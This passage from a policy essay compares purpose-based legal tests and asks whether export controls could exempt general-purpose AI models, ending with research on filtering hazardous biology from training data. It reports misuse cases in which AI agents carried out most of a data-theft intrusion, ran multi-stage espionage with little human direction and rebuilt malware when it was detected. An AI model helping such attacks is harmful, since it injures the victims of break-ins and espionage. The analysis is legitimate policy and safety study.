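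Decontrol note (j) supports the same reading. It releases certain items designed for a "connected civil industry application", such as a networked sensor in a factory, if their encryption is standard and users cannot easily change it. The Hong Kong list defines such an application as one other than information security, digital communication, or "general purpose networking or computing". The words "general purpose" would be unnecessary if the definition excluded all computing.

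The best reading is that the list determines which fields are sensitive, and a product's generality determines whether it belongs to computing or communications rather than to the activity it serves. Generality makes no difference for information security products, which cannot qualify for the exclusion however narrow they are, or for robots, whose work is clearly not computing. It matters most for products that only process or transmit information, as AI models do. Such a product can usually qualify only if it has a more specific function.

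BIS does not explain why it draws the line there, but note (j) gives some support to the idea that the real concern is the owner's freedom to choose what to encrypt. A networked device can qualify if its encryption protects only "non-arbitrary data", apart from routine administration. The Hong Kong list defines this as sensor or metering data, such as temperature or flow rate, that the user cannot change. A criminal can't hide a message in a pressure reading that the device generates by itself. The learning laptop and the meter chip instead limit whom the user can reach with encryption. An ordinary laptop has neither restriction. If this explanation is right, specificity is a convenient sign that the user has little control over the encryption, but the repair app shows that the sign is imperfect.

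## Other legal tests that sort things by their purpose

The encryption exclusion depends on an item's obvious or main purpose. Four other legal tests also sort multi-use items by purpose, but they depend on different facts. They are the "specially designed" test in the US control list, the Wassenaar control on hacking tools, the treaty definition of a chemical weapon, and the copyright rule that protected the video recorder. An item that passes one of these tests can easily fail another.

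### "Specially designed"

Many entries on the US list cover items "specially designed" for a sensitive use, including a 2020 control on AI software for analyzing geospatial imagery. Unlike "primary function", this phrase has a definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it with a broad "catch" that covers items, followed by a list of "releases" that exclude some of them.

The catch covers an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the performance, characteristics or functions that the entry describes. It also covers parts, components, accessories, attachments and software for use in or with a listed item.

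BIS illustrates the rule about properties with a garage door opener. Entry 1A007 covers equipment specially designed to set off explosives electrically. Someone could use an opener to send a signal to a bomb, but BIS excludes it from the entry because it has a short range and its encoding is less advanced than detonation equipment usually needs. A device with a longer range, encoding that prevents interference and signals specific to blasting caps would be covered.

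The releases apply only to parts, components, accessories, attachments and software. A complete machine that meets the catch cannot use them. An eligible item escapes if any of these is true:

1. Officials have already ruled that it is EAR99 or belongs under an entry that does not use the phrase.
2. It is a screw, washer, spring or similar piece of minor hardware.
3. It is equivalent to a part already used in a production item that is either unlisted or subject only to anti-terrorism controls.
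4. Its developer knew that it would go into both listed products and products that are unlisted or subject only to anti-terrorism controls.
5. Its developer made it as a general-purpose item, with no particular product or type of product in mind.
6. Its developer made it only for unlisted products, or for a mix of those and products subject only to anti-terrorism controls.

An exporter who relies on the developer's plans (grounds 4 to 6) needs documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts. Without them, the exporter cannot use the release.

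Suppose a company develops a cooling fan for the electronics in both a fighter jet and an airliner. The catch covers the fan because it is for use in a military aircraft, but company records showing that it was planned for both markets release it. If the company had designed the fan for the fighter alone, it would stay under control, at least until an airliner in production used the same fan. A primary-function test for aircraft parts would probably release the fan in all of these cases, because its function is to cool electronics.

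The two tests differ more sharply on generality. A developer can get a part released from "specially designed" by showing that the part is general-purpose, whereas BIS's Wi-Fi chip stays under the encryption controls because it is general-purpose. This seems to be because the tests start from opposite presumptions. Control under "specially designed" depends on a link to a sensitive product, and release under the encryption exclusion depends on a link to some activity outside the listed fields, but a general-purpose item has neither.

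An AI developer would prefer the first approach, but the releases cover software and not technology, and the short-lived US entry for model weights classed them as technology. The releases also depend heavily on paperwork. Two identical fans can be classified differently because only one company wrote down its plans for the civilian market.

### Intrusion software

In 2013 the Wassenaar members tried to control hacking tools with similar wording. They wanted to protect activists and dissidents from government surveillance, according to Bratus, Capelis and colleagues in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (2014).

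The members defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. It also had to either extract or change data, or alter a program's "standard execution path" so that the program ran instructions from outside. The members controlled the equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. According to Bratus and colleagues, they apparently left it out so that researchers could keep exchanging samples of malicious code.

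This did not protect researchers as much as the members had hoped. Defenders also study exploits, code that takes advantage of a security flaw, increasingly by sharing tools that find flaws and generate exploits automatically. The entries covered those tools. Many ordinary programs, including antivirus products and operating systems, also alter execution paths. Bratus and colleagues gave the example of Detours, a Microsoft library that programmers use to patch, monitor and debug other software, and thought it fit the definition "squarely". That is debatable, because the definition also required that the software be designed to evade monitoring or defeat protections, and it exempted debuggers. Still, a company selling such a library would have had trouble being sure whether the definition covered it.

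The Wassenaar members tried to describe a technical capability without judging anyone's intentions. Bratus (2015) argued in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* that they failed, because a program's only "standard" path is the one its programmers intended. A security patch also makes a program do something its programmers did not originally plan.

These problems arose in practice when the United States tried to adopt the control. In May 2015, BIS published *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* in the Federal Register, proposing to require a license for every destination but Canada, with almost no exceptions. The proposal expressly covered penetration-testing products, which security firms use to find weaknesses in a client's network by breaking into it with permission. It also covered proprietary research on vulnerabilities. Officials would by default refuse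 a license for anything that supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.

People disagreed about what the proposal meant. According to Threatpost, BIS official Randy Wheeler said that it controlled developing or testing an exploit but not vulnerability research. Privacy International, in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), read the controls as not restricting developing or selling exploits. BIS published a clarification, but Bratus, then at Dartmouth College, replied in a public comment that it resolved neither the proposal's breadth nor its ambiguity. Lemos reported in *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research* (2015) that Symantec, FireEye, Cisco and Google also criticized the proposal.

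The Bureau of Industry and Security received almost 300 comments, according to its *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters objected that the entries were too broad, described the technology inaccurately, and burdened legitimate business, and that the control on technology could cripple research. The United States dropped the proposal and went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate.

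In December 2017, the members agreed to narrow the hardware and software entries to tools for "command and control" of intrusion software, to exclude technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents, and to exclude products limited to basic software updates. The US version took effect in January 2022 with a new License Exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). The exception permits exports to most destinations but restricts sales to many governments and to some private buyers in countries of concern. Exporters cannot use it if they know or have reason to know that someone will use the item on a system without the system owner's authorization.

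Under the 2015 proposal, a penetration-testing product would have needed a license for nearly every foreign sale. Under the current rule, a version that the narrower entry still covers can be exported to a bank in São Paulo under License Exception ACE, if the encryption entries do not also cover it. The primary-function test would give a result closer to the 2015 proposal. The product's main function is to test information security by defeating it, so it could not qualify for the exclusion, regardless of who buys it.

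An attacker and a hired tester can run the same program against the same network. Only the tester has the owner's permission, and that permission is not a property of the software. The members' original wording was therefore unlikely to distinguish between them, whereas the condition in ACE depends directly on the owner's permission.

### The general purpose criterion for chemical weapons

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". To qualify for this exception, their types and quantities must also be consistent with those purposes. The article, available on the website of the OPCW, the organization that implements the treaty, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation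 or permanent harm.

People call this rule the general purpose criterion. The name refers to the purposes of whoever has the chemical, not to the chemical's versatility. Permitted purposes are broad. The list in Kiribati's law implementing the treaty begins with industrial, agricultural, research, medical and pharmaceutical purposes.

Waterworks use chlorine to disinfect drinking water, and armies have used it to kill people. A city's normal supply for its waterworks is not a chemical weapon, but an identical cylinder is one if an armed group acquires it to release in a village. A primary-function test would treat both cylinders alike. It would probably exempt both from control, including the armed group's, because chlorine's ordinary uses are industrial.

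The criterion's weakness is that officials can't see intentions. The condition on types and quantities helps, because officials have reason to question a waterworks that holds fifty times the chlorine it could ever use. It would help much less with software. One copy of a program can serve any number of uses, so officials could infer almost nothing about a buyer's plans from the size of an order for model weights.

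The treaty also has a test based on design rather than intention, which covers munitions and devices "specifically designed" to cause death or harm by releasing toxic chemicals. A shell built to spread nerve agent has hardly any other use, so its design is enough to classify it. Chlorine has to be judged by intention because the chemical itself gives little indication of its purpose.

### Substantial noninfringing uses

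Copyright law gives sellers of multi-use products much more protection. In *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1984), Universal and Disney sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorder to copy their programs from television. The studios wanted damages and an injunction against selling the machine.

The Court ruled for Sony, borrowing a principle from patent law that selling an ordinary article of commerce does not make the seller responsible for a buyer's infringement. The product need only be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Surveys by both sides showed that most owners mainly recorded programs to watch once at a later time. The Court considered this lawful, partly because many broadcasters did not object and partly because private home recording was fair use even when they objected.

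The Court decided the case five to four and declined to say how much lawful use is enough. Ochoa (2026) points out in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority worded its standard three different ways in three consecutive sentences.

Video recorders are also among BIS's 2010 examples of products outside the encryption controls, so the Betamax's successors pass both tests, but for different reasons. BIS looked at a recorder's main purpose, whereas under *Sony* a secondary use can protect the seller if it is substantial. In Sony's survey, sports made up only 7.3 percent of Betamax use, yet the Court counted recordings of sports among the authorized uses that helped Sony's case.

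This standard would be far too generous as an export rule, because dual-use items have commercial applications by definition and nearly all of them would pass. It makes more sense in copyright, where the usual harm is lost income, and the studios in this case had admitted that they had not yet been harmed.

The U.S. Supreme Court limited the protection in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005). Grokster distributed file-sharing software that could exchange any kind of file, but people mostly used it to copy music and films illegally. A lower court had thought the possible lawful uses were enough to protect Grokster. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that a company is liable if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright", as shown by its words or other active steps.

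According to Ochoa, the Court relied on three pieces of evidence against Grokster and another distributor. The distributors had courted former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service. They had not tried to develop filters, and their advertising income grew as people used the software more. Neither the lack of filters nor knowledge that users infringed would have been enough by itself.

None of this conduct would have affected the result of a primary-function test. If Grokster's software had used strong encryption, it would have stayed under the encryption controls because its main function was to send and receive information. The same would have been true of a file-sharing program whose users and distributor obeyed the law.

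The Court narrowed liability again in March 2026, when it threw out a $1 billion verdict against the internet provider Cox. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is now liable for contributory infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service "tailored" to it. According to the report, the decision will likely make it harder to hold AI companies liable for what their users copy.

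Ochoa objects that the Court ignored the difference between products and services. Sony had no further contact with a recorder after selling it, but Cox had a continuing relationship with its subscribers and could cut them off. A similar difference separates a developer that exports model weights from one that runs the model on its own servers. Sony is the closer comparison for an export control on weights, because the developer may never learn what the buyer does with them.

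### Where each test goes wrong

The tests make different mistakes because they depend on different facts. The 2013 intrusion software control and the "specially designed" test depend mostly on design, *Sony* on whether a lawful use is possible, and the chemical weapons criterion on intention. The primary-function test is closest to the design tests, but it also depends on how that kind of product is expected to be used.

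| Test | What decides the result | Likely mistake with a multi-use item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary function | The item's obvious or main purpose | Overlooks a dangerous minor use |
| "Specially designed" | The item's properties and development history | Releases a sensitive part because its maker also planned civilian sales |
| Intrusion software, 2013 wording | Techniques that the software is designed to use or support | Catches defenders who need the same techniques as attackers |
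| General purpose criterion | The holder's intention, checked against types and quantities | Misses a holder who conceals a harmful plan |
| Substantial noninfringing uses | Whether a substantial lawful use is possible | Releases almost everything |

Lawmakers and judges have often corrected a test by adding one of a different kind. *Grokster* added the seller's conduct to a rule about possible uses, and ACE added the owner's authorization to a rule about design. The EAR similarly supplements the encryption exclusion with prohibitions on certain users and uses. These prohibitions matter little for a refrigerator, whose encryption would hardly help a criminal. They would matter much more for a product with dangerous minor uses, but their effectiveness depends on how well the exporter knows the buyer.

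## The case for exempting general-purpose models, premise by premise

A developer who wanted export controls to leave its general-purpose model alone could borrow the reasoning behind the encryption exclusion. The argument would go like this:

1. A control should reach an item only if the sensitive function is what the item is for.
2. A general-purpose model has a main function, and it is not a sensitive one.
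3. The model's hazardous uses are incidental.
4. Incidental sensitive functions add little risk.

So governments should exempt the model.

None of the works cited here proposes exactly this exemption, but people have held something close to each premise. In 2010, TechAmerica and the Alliance for Network Security wanted the encryption category to cover only items whose primary function is information security, which is premise 1 applied to one field. The Semiconductor Industry Association argued that a general-purpose processor keeps its primary function when a manufacturer adds encryption to it. AI companies treat attacks carried out with their models as violations of their rules rather than as a purpose of the models. The US government relied on a finding of low risk when it released refrigerators and games from encryption controls.

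The first two premises, that only purpose matters and that a model's purpose is harmless, would be enough to imply the exemption, however dangerous the model's other uses are. Few people would accept that without some assurance about the danger, and the claims about incidental uses provide it.

### Should an item's purpose decide?

Among works on the cost of AI export controls, Cremean's *AI Export Controls* (2025) comes closest to arguing that general-purpose models should be exempt. Cremean argues that broad controls on AI software would reduce American companies' sales, and therefore their research funding, while doing little to stop foreign developers from building similar products. Because AI has applications in many industries, Cremean would list an AI product only in sectors where its military uses outweigh its civilian ones.

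Weighing uses in this way can give a different answer from asking what an item is for. Cremean's example of AI worth controlling is software that analyzes satellite images and could show an adversary where an American military asset is. Elsewhere, Cremean mentions environmental monitoring, urban planning and disaster response as civilian uses of similar services. Civilian uses might well outnumber military ones, but Cremean's point is that the military use is far graver. By the same reasoning, a government could control a general-purpose model that nearly everyone used for ordinary work, if the remaining use was grave enough.

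Premise 1 is attractive mainly because it limits what export controls cover. Almost anything can contribute to a weapon. Cremean notes that bomb-makers can use ammonium nitrate fertilizer, and that even the microchips in refrigerators and breast pumps can end up in weapons. A government that controlled everything with a possible military use would have to license a large part of ordinary trade.

But this shows only that possible misuse is too broad a ground for control, and there are other ways to narrow it. For fertilizer, Cremean would weigh commercial value against the likelihood of misuse and consider whether buyers could get the product elsewhere. Its use in growing crops is only part of that calculation.

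Existing controls don't follow premise 1 either. Hardly anyone buys a laptop for its encryption, yet the encryption entries cover ordinary laptops. Even when the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted Note 4, it relied on the finding of low risk and not only on a product's harmless purpose.

The premise is easier to defend if it claims only that a harmless purpose is a good reason to exempt an item whose sensitive function adds little risk. The refrigerator meets that condition. But this version doesn't justify exempting an AI model until somebody has shown that the risk is low, so the argument depends mostly on premise 4.

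### Is "assistance" a function?

A developer trying to identify a model's main function might start with how people use it. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. By mid-2025, about 29 percent of use was practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice. Writing and seeking information each made up about 24 percent. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reported that these were still the top three uses. By then, ChatGPT had more than a billion users.

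None of these sounds like a sensitive function, so the second half of premise 2 looks plausible. It is harder to say which of them is the main function. Writing was the most common use in July 2024, at 36 percent, so if the main function were simply the most common use, ChatGPT would have changed from a writing tool to an advice tool within a year. The answer also varies between products. Programming made up only 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages, but Chatterji and colleagues cite 33 percent for work-related conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model.

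More recent data make it even harder to pick one use. Anthropic (2026) sorted what Claude produced in its conversations into more than 30 types. Explanations were the most common, at only 17 percent, and code and other technical work accounted for about a sixth. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks made up 19 percent of traffic on Claude's website in February 2026, down from 24 percent three months earlier. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), individual users doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried within six months of signing up.

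A developer would therefore have to choose a word broad enough to cover all of this, and "assistance" is the obvious candidate. But "assistance" seems to be the same kind of label as "general-purpose computing", the function that keeps a laptop subject to export controls. Naming a function normally rules out others, so a machine for selling drinks is not for repairing cars, but "assistance" rules out almost nothing that a person can do with text, images or code.

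If a general-purpose model's main function is assistance, that function includes hazardous uses. Helping someone write malware (software that damages or takes over a computer) is assistance, so it is part of the main function rather than incidental to it. The developer could instead say that the model has a set of functions, such as writing, tutoring and programming, but would then have to explain why the set excludes finding security flaws in code, which programmers want a model to do.

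One reasonable reply is that the laptop fails because computers are on the encryption rule's list, but the drafters of an AI rule would write their own. They could include attacks on networks and weapon design but not general assistance, and the model's breadth would then count against it no more than a factory robot's does.

This would make premise 2 true, but only because the drafters chose to make it true. The encryption rule gives little support for that choice, since a model's user has much the same freedom as a computer's owner. Drafters would need another reason to leave general assistance off the list, presumably that such assistance adds little risk.

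The usage figures are also weaker evidence of function than they look. BIS's examples of primary function don't rely on such figures. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs through September 2026, leaves out business accounts and the company's coding product, so OpenAI says it probably understates business and technical use. The figures also describe services that the developers run themselves, whereas an export control on model weights would apply to copies that buyers run on their own machines, for purposes that no developer's survey would record.

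### Four senses of "incidental"

Premise 3 is ambiguous, because people call a use incidental for at least four different reasons:

- **Rare:** hazardous requests are a small share of all requests.
- **Unintended:** the developer did not make the model for hazardous uses and may try to prevent them.
- **Dependent on the main function:** the hazardous function has no separate role, and exists only as part of the main one or in support of it.
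- **Small in effect:** the hazardous uses do little damage.

A use of a general-purpose model can be unintended, rely on ordinary functions, have little effect or be rare, and one of these properties does not imply the others. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to produce social media comments and cartoons. One group blamed data centers for high electricity prices, and the other attacked American tariffs. The operators used ordinary writing and image functions for a purpose that OpenAI forbids, and most of the posts it identified got little or no response. These uses were therefore unintended and small in effect, but OpenAI does not indicate how rare such operations are.

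Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal, suspected by Anthropic of belonging to an extortion group called ShinyHunters, who broke into a software company and used that access to take data from roughly 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work. Anthropic did not intend this use any more than OpenAI intended the cartoons, and it may have been just as rare, but its effect was not small.

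Developers don't intend their models to be used for attacks, but they often intend them to have the skills that attacks require. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) explain in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that Anthropic uses a verification program for the riskier requests that both attackers and defenders make, so that defenders can keep using Claude for them. A company that runs such a program wants its model to be good at this work, while keeping attackers from using it.

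The developer relies on the encryption rule as a precedent, so it also matters which sense that rule uses. BIS can exclude a connected refrigerator because its encryption only supports the main function, even though the maker included the encryption deliberately and it may run all day.

A developer who shows that hazardous requests are rare and unwelcome has therefore not yet shown that they are incidental in the way the refrigerator's encryption is. The refrigerator's encryption supports its ordinary function, whereas in the case of the cartoons, influence operators used an ordinary function for a hazardous purpose. A further problem is whether a model's hazardous capability can be separated from its ordinary ones at all.

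### What rarity can establish

The large usage studies cannot measure how rare misuse is, although rarity seems the easiest sense of "incidental" to measure. Chatterji and colleagues sorted messages into 24 categories, none of them for misuse. Their software would probably have filed a request for malware under computer programming and a propagandist's request under writing. They also left out deleted conversations and accounts that OpenAI had banned, where one would expect to find much of the misuse. These choices were sensible in a study of the economic value of chatbots, but they mean that the lack of attacks in its results is not evidence that there were none.

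Even a study designed to find misuse could easily miss it at this scale. If one message in a million is hazardous, a random sample of 1.1 million messages would contain about one hazardous message on average and would have about a one in three chance of containing none.

Suppose the software makes no mistakes and the researchers find no hazardous messages. As a rule of thumb, the 95 percent upper limit on the true rate is then three divided by the sample size, or about 2.7 per million. ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so finding none in the sample would have been compatible with about 7,000 hazardous messages a day.

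Developers' misuse reports have the opposite problem, because they cover only misuse. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 560 had used Claude to develop malware. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

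None of these figures is a rate of misuse among Claude's users. Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts from a larger set of banned ones because they had enough detail to classify what the attackers did. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse". The reports show that serious misuse happens and roughly what it looks like, but not whether it accounts for one request in a thousand or one in a hundred million.

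The answer would also depend on whether one counts requests or campaigns. One attacker may send thousands of requests, many of which look harmless individually. Guru and colleagues gave their maximum risk score to the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025. The group used about as many distinct techniques as dozens of accounts with medium scores, but it stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human direction. Its activity might barely register in a count of requests, even though the campaign was one of the most serious that Anthropic had seen.

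It seems very likely that most people use these models for ordinary purposes, which supports the claim that attacks are not what the models are for. It also means that a control would mostly inconvenience people doing nothing wrong. But it does not show that the total harm is small, because a small share of a very large number of uses can still be many attacks.

### How much harm incidental uses add

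A simple formula makes this easier to see:

**added harm = requests × hazardous share × added help × harm per success**

"Requests" is the number of requests people make in a given period, and "hazardous share" is the fraction in which they ask for help causing grave harm. "Added help" is the average number of successful attacks per hazardous request beyond what the same people would have managed without the model. "Harm per success" is the average damage from each of these extra attacks, in money, lives or any other unit.

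In an invented example, a billion people each send a general-purpose model one request a day, and one request in a million is hazardous. A specialist tool gets 1,000 requests a day, but half of them are hazardous.

| | General-purpose model | Specialist tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests per day | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Hazardous share | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Hazardous requests per day | 1,000 | 500 |

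The general-purpose model receives twice as many hazardous requests as the tool, even though almost everyone uses the model for something else. If one in a hundred hazardous requests to either leads to an extra successful attack, the model adds ten attacks a day and the tool adds five. A primary-function test would probably exempt the model and control the tool.

The numbers are made up, but a billion requests a day is realistic, since ChatGPT received about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. At that volume, the hazardous share would have to fall to about one in five million for the general-purpose model to receive as few hazardous requests as the specialist tool.

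The example does not show that general-purpose models are more dangerous than specialist tools. A tool designed for attacks will presumably be better at them. If it gave more than twice as much added help per hazardous request as the model in the table, it would do more harm, assuming that each success did equal damage. Premise 4 may therefore be true of a particular model, but establishing that requires looking at all four factors, and the model's main function gives direct information about only one, the hazardous share.

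That share does affect how much harmless use a control would block. If a government could block both products completely, then for each hazardous request it stopped, it would also stop one harmless request to the tool or 999,999 to the model. This is a serious argument for leniency toward general-purpose models, and it is close to Cremean's. But the argument is that control would block too much harmless use, which doesn't mean the risk is small, and it would weaken as the harm per success increased.

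The hazardous share also depends on who is using the model. A developer that runs its own service can keep the share down by refusing requests and banning accounts, but it loses most of that influence when it exports the weights. If a criminal group obtained a copy, that copy might receive 1,000 requests a day, half of them hazardous. Its figures would then match those of the specialist tool, even though a billion other people were using the same model for homework and recipes.

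Multiplying the four averages will underestimate the total harm if the most capable attackers also get the most help from a model and choose the most valuable targets. A more careful estimate would calculate the harm separately for each kind of attacker and add up the results.

Guru and colleagues object to multiplication for a different reason. A single zero would make the whole score zero, however high the other components were, so they scored attackers by adding three components: the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. In their example, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. Multiplication would give a risk of zero because the user has no malicious intent, although the model has plainly provided dangerous help.

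This is a good reason not to multiply when deciding which accounts to investigate. It is a weaker objection to using the formula for expected harm, since Guru and colleagues say their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. If a model really gives no added help, it adds no harm, but it would be a mistake to enter a zero just because nobody has found any victims yet.

### When the same help is available elsewhere

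The developer's most promising reply is that the model may give an attacker almost no additional help if the same answer is available from a search engine, a textbook or another company's model. It would then make no difference whether the model received a thousand hazardous requests a day or a million.

Developers do argue along these lines. When US officials restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company replied that other models already offered the capability in question. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, calls this an incremental-risk argument and contrasts it with controlling a sensitive capability wherever it appears, but does not choose between the two. Controlling a capability that is already widespread imposes burdens and denies an adversary very little. But a government that waits for proof that a capability is new may act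 too late, because it can't take back a capability that has spread.

The evidence on how much models help attackers has changed quickly. OpenAI (2025) reported in October that the people it had caught were using AI to speed up familiar methods and were not gaining new offensive capabilities from its models. Speeding up familiar methods still helps attackers, because one who needs a day for each victim instead of a week can attack seven times as many in the same period.

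By September 2026, Anthropic was describing much larger effects. It defines "uplift" as how much more harm people cause with AI than without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of their operations. It concluded that individuals were now attacking many victims in campaigns that would have required numerous skilled operators a year earlier. In one espionage operation, which it linked to Russia, AI agents automatically rebuilt the attackers' malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic based these judgments on unusual cases, without comparing the attackers to similar ones who had no AI. But all the cyber cases involved models below the company's most capable class, so it would be hard to argue that only the best models provide meaningful help.

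Evidence that AI helps attackers does not establish how much any one model adds, because an attacker may have several to choose from. Suppose an attack succeeds 1 percent of the time without AI and 5 percent of the time with any one of three equally good models. If a government withdrew one, the attacker would switch to another and lose nothing, so each developer could truthfully say that its model made no difference. But together the three models raise the success rate by four percentage points, and a government that exempted each of them for this reason would leave the whole increase in place.

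In practice the models may also complement each other. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation, alongside ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts. It would then be hard to tell how much any one of them contributed to the result.

If the other two models come from companies in the same country, or in countries that would adopt the same control, the government can consider all three together. But if anyone can already download an equivalent model from abroad, controlling the domestic one achieves little, and Cremean thinks the United States should try to dominate the market instead. Cremean accepts that controls may still make sense for breakthroughs that are unlikely to exist elsewhere.

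The reply about availability can therefore justify releasing some models, but not because of what they are for. The same reasoning would justify releasing a program that does nothing but break codes, if anyone could already download it from a dozen foreign websites, because its release would also add almost no help. It would not justify releasing a general-purpose model that was the first to offer some dangerous kind of help, no matter how many people used it for ordinary tasks such as writing letters.

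## Whether a hazardous capability can be said only to support the main function

Note 4 excluded a product from the encryption controls only if its main function was harmless and, under condition (b), its encryption did no more than support that function. A developer who cites the exclusion as a precedent for AI would have to show something similar about a model's hazardous capabilities.

### The car phone and the exercise bike

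Since 2017, paragraph 5A002.a.4 has taken the place of condition (b). It applies only to items that paragraphs a.1 to a.3 leave out, so a car can fall under it but a laptop can't. According to the text in the Export Law Blog, a.4 catches such an item if its encryption meets two conditions:

- It supports a non-primary function of the item.
- It comes from built-in equipment or software that the encryption entries would cover if someone exported it separately.

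The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives two examples of products that fall outside 5A002. One is a car with a built-in mobile phone that performs all of the car's encryption. Phone calls are not part of driving, so the car meets the first condition for control. But it doesn't meet the second, because the phone is a mass-market product that 5A002 would not cover if it were sold separately. The other example, an exercise bike with a built-in web browser, falls outside 5A002 for the same reason.

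The result would probably change if the carmaker installed a specialized encrypted radio that did not qualify as a mass-market product. The car's primary function would still be driving, but a.4 would cover the car. Otherwise, an exporter could ship a controlled radio without a license by installing it in a car.

Encryption in an ordinary product can therefore be acceptable either because it serves the main function, as when a vending machine encrypts a message that it has run out of soda, or because it comes from a part that 5A002 and its companion entries would not cover anyway. In both cases an official must be able to find the encryption and determine what it does, which is usually easy. A refrigerator's encryption, for example, protects the refrigerator's own messages, and the owner can't readily use it to protect others.

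Nothing in a model's weights file marks some weights as virology and others as grammar, so researchers have approached the problem by experiment. They build models that lack some body of knowledge, measure what else the models lose, and test how easily the knowledge comes back.

### Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data

The simplest method is to keep the relevant text out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They compiled a list of terms from papers on dual-use biology and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. In the strictest version, they dropped all the flagged documents, which made up 8 to 9 percent of the total. In a milder version, they kept flagged documents from the last stage of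 training if a small AI classifier rated them harmless.

The researchers tested the models on a public set of questions that experts had written as a safe stand-in for the knowledge a weapon-maker would want, on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. When the models rated each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The researchers found no overall loss on general tests of subjects such as law, history and everyday reasoning.

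In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to separate capabilities more precisely by removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. A model could then learn from an article about farming without learning from its one sentence on disease. Their models had at most 1.8 billion weights, too few to show dangerous skills, so they removed medicine as a substitute and tried to keep biology. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It got slightly worse at biology, but no worse at subjects less related to medicine.

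Filtering also works selectively on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left viral proteins out of the training data for models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Larger models are normally better at predicting the effects of mutations. Without the viral data, increasing model size produced only 36 percent of the usual improvement on viral proteins, but 99 percent on other proteins. Much of the loss was in predictions about retroviruses, and the filter made almost no difference for some other virus families.

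These results suggest that developers can separate some hazardous biology from the rest of what a model knows, though only crudely. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works here because precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data. They do not expect filtering to work for general tendencies, such as toxic language, which require no special knowledge.

Filtering removes facts from a model but can leave its ability to use them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. As the researchers point out, this may matter little if the user could have found and understood the paper alone. It matters more if the user can find the paper but can't understand it.

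### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A filtered model is also less useful to legitimate virologists. An alternative is to let the model learn the hazardous subject, but only in weights that the developer can later delete.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. Training on articles labeled as biology could change only a small reserved share of the weights in each layer, and the researchers set those weights to zero after training. At any level of general knowledge, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. Training it to the same general standard as an ordinary model took about 5 percent more computing power.

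Reserved weights are appealing partly because they can limit the effect of wrong labels, which are common. Shilov and colleagues note that the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, when set to catch 98 percent of hazardous documents, was right about only 44 percent of those it flagged. A filter has no effect on the documents it misses. With reserved weights, a missed document still tends to change mostly the weights that already specialize in its subject, so deleting those weights removes much of what the model learned from the document.

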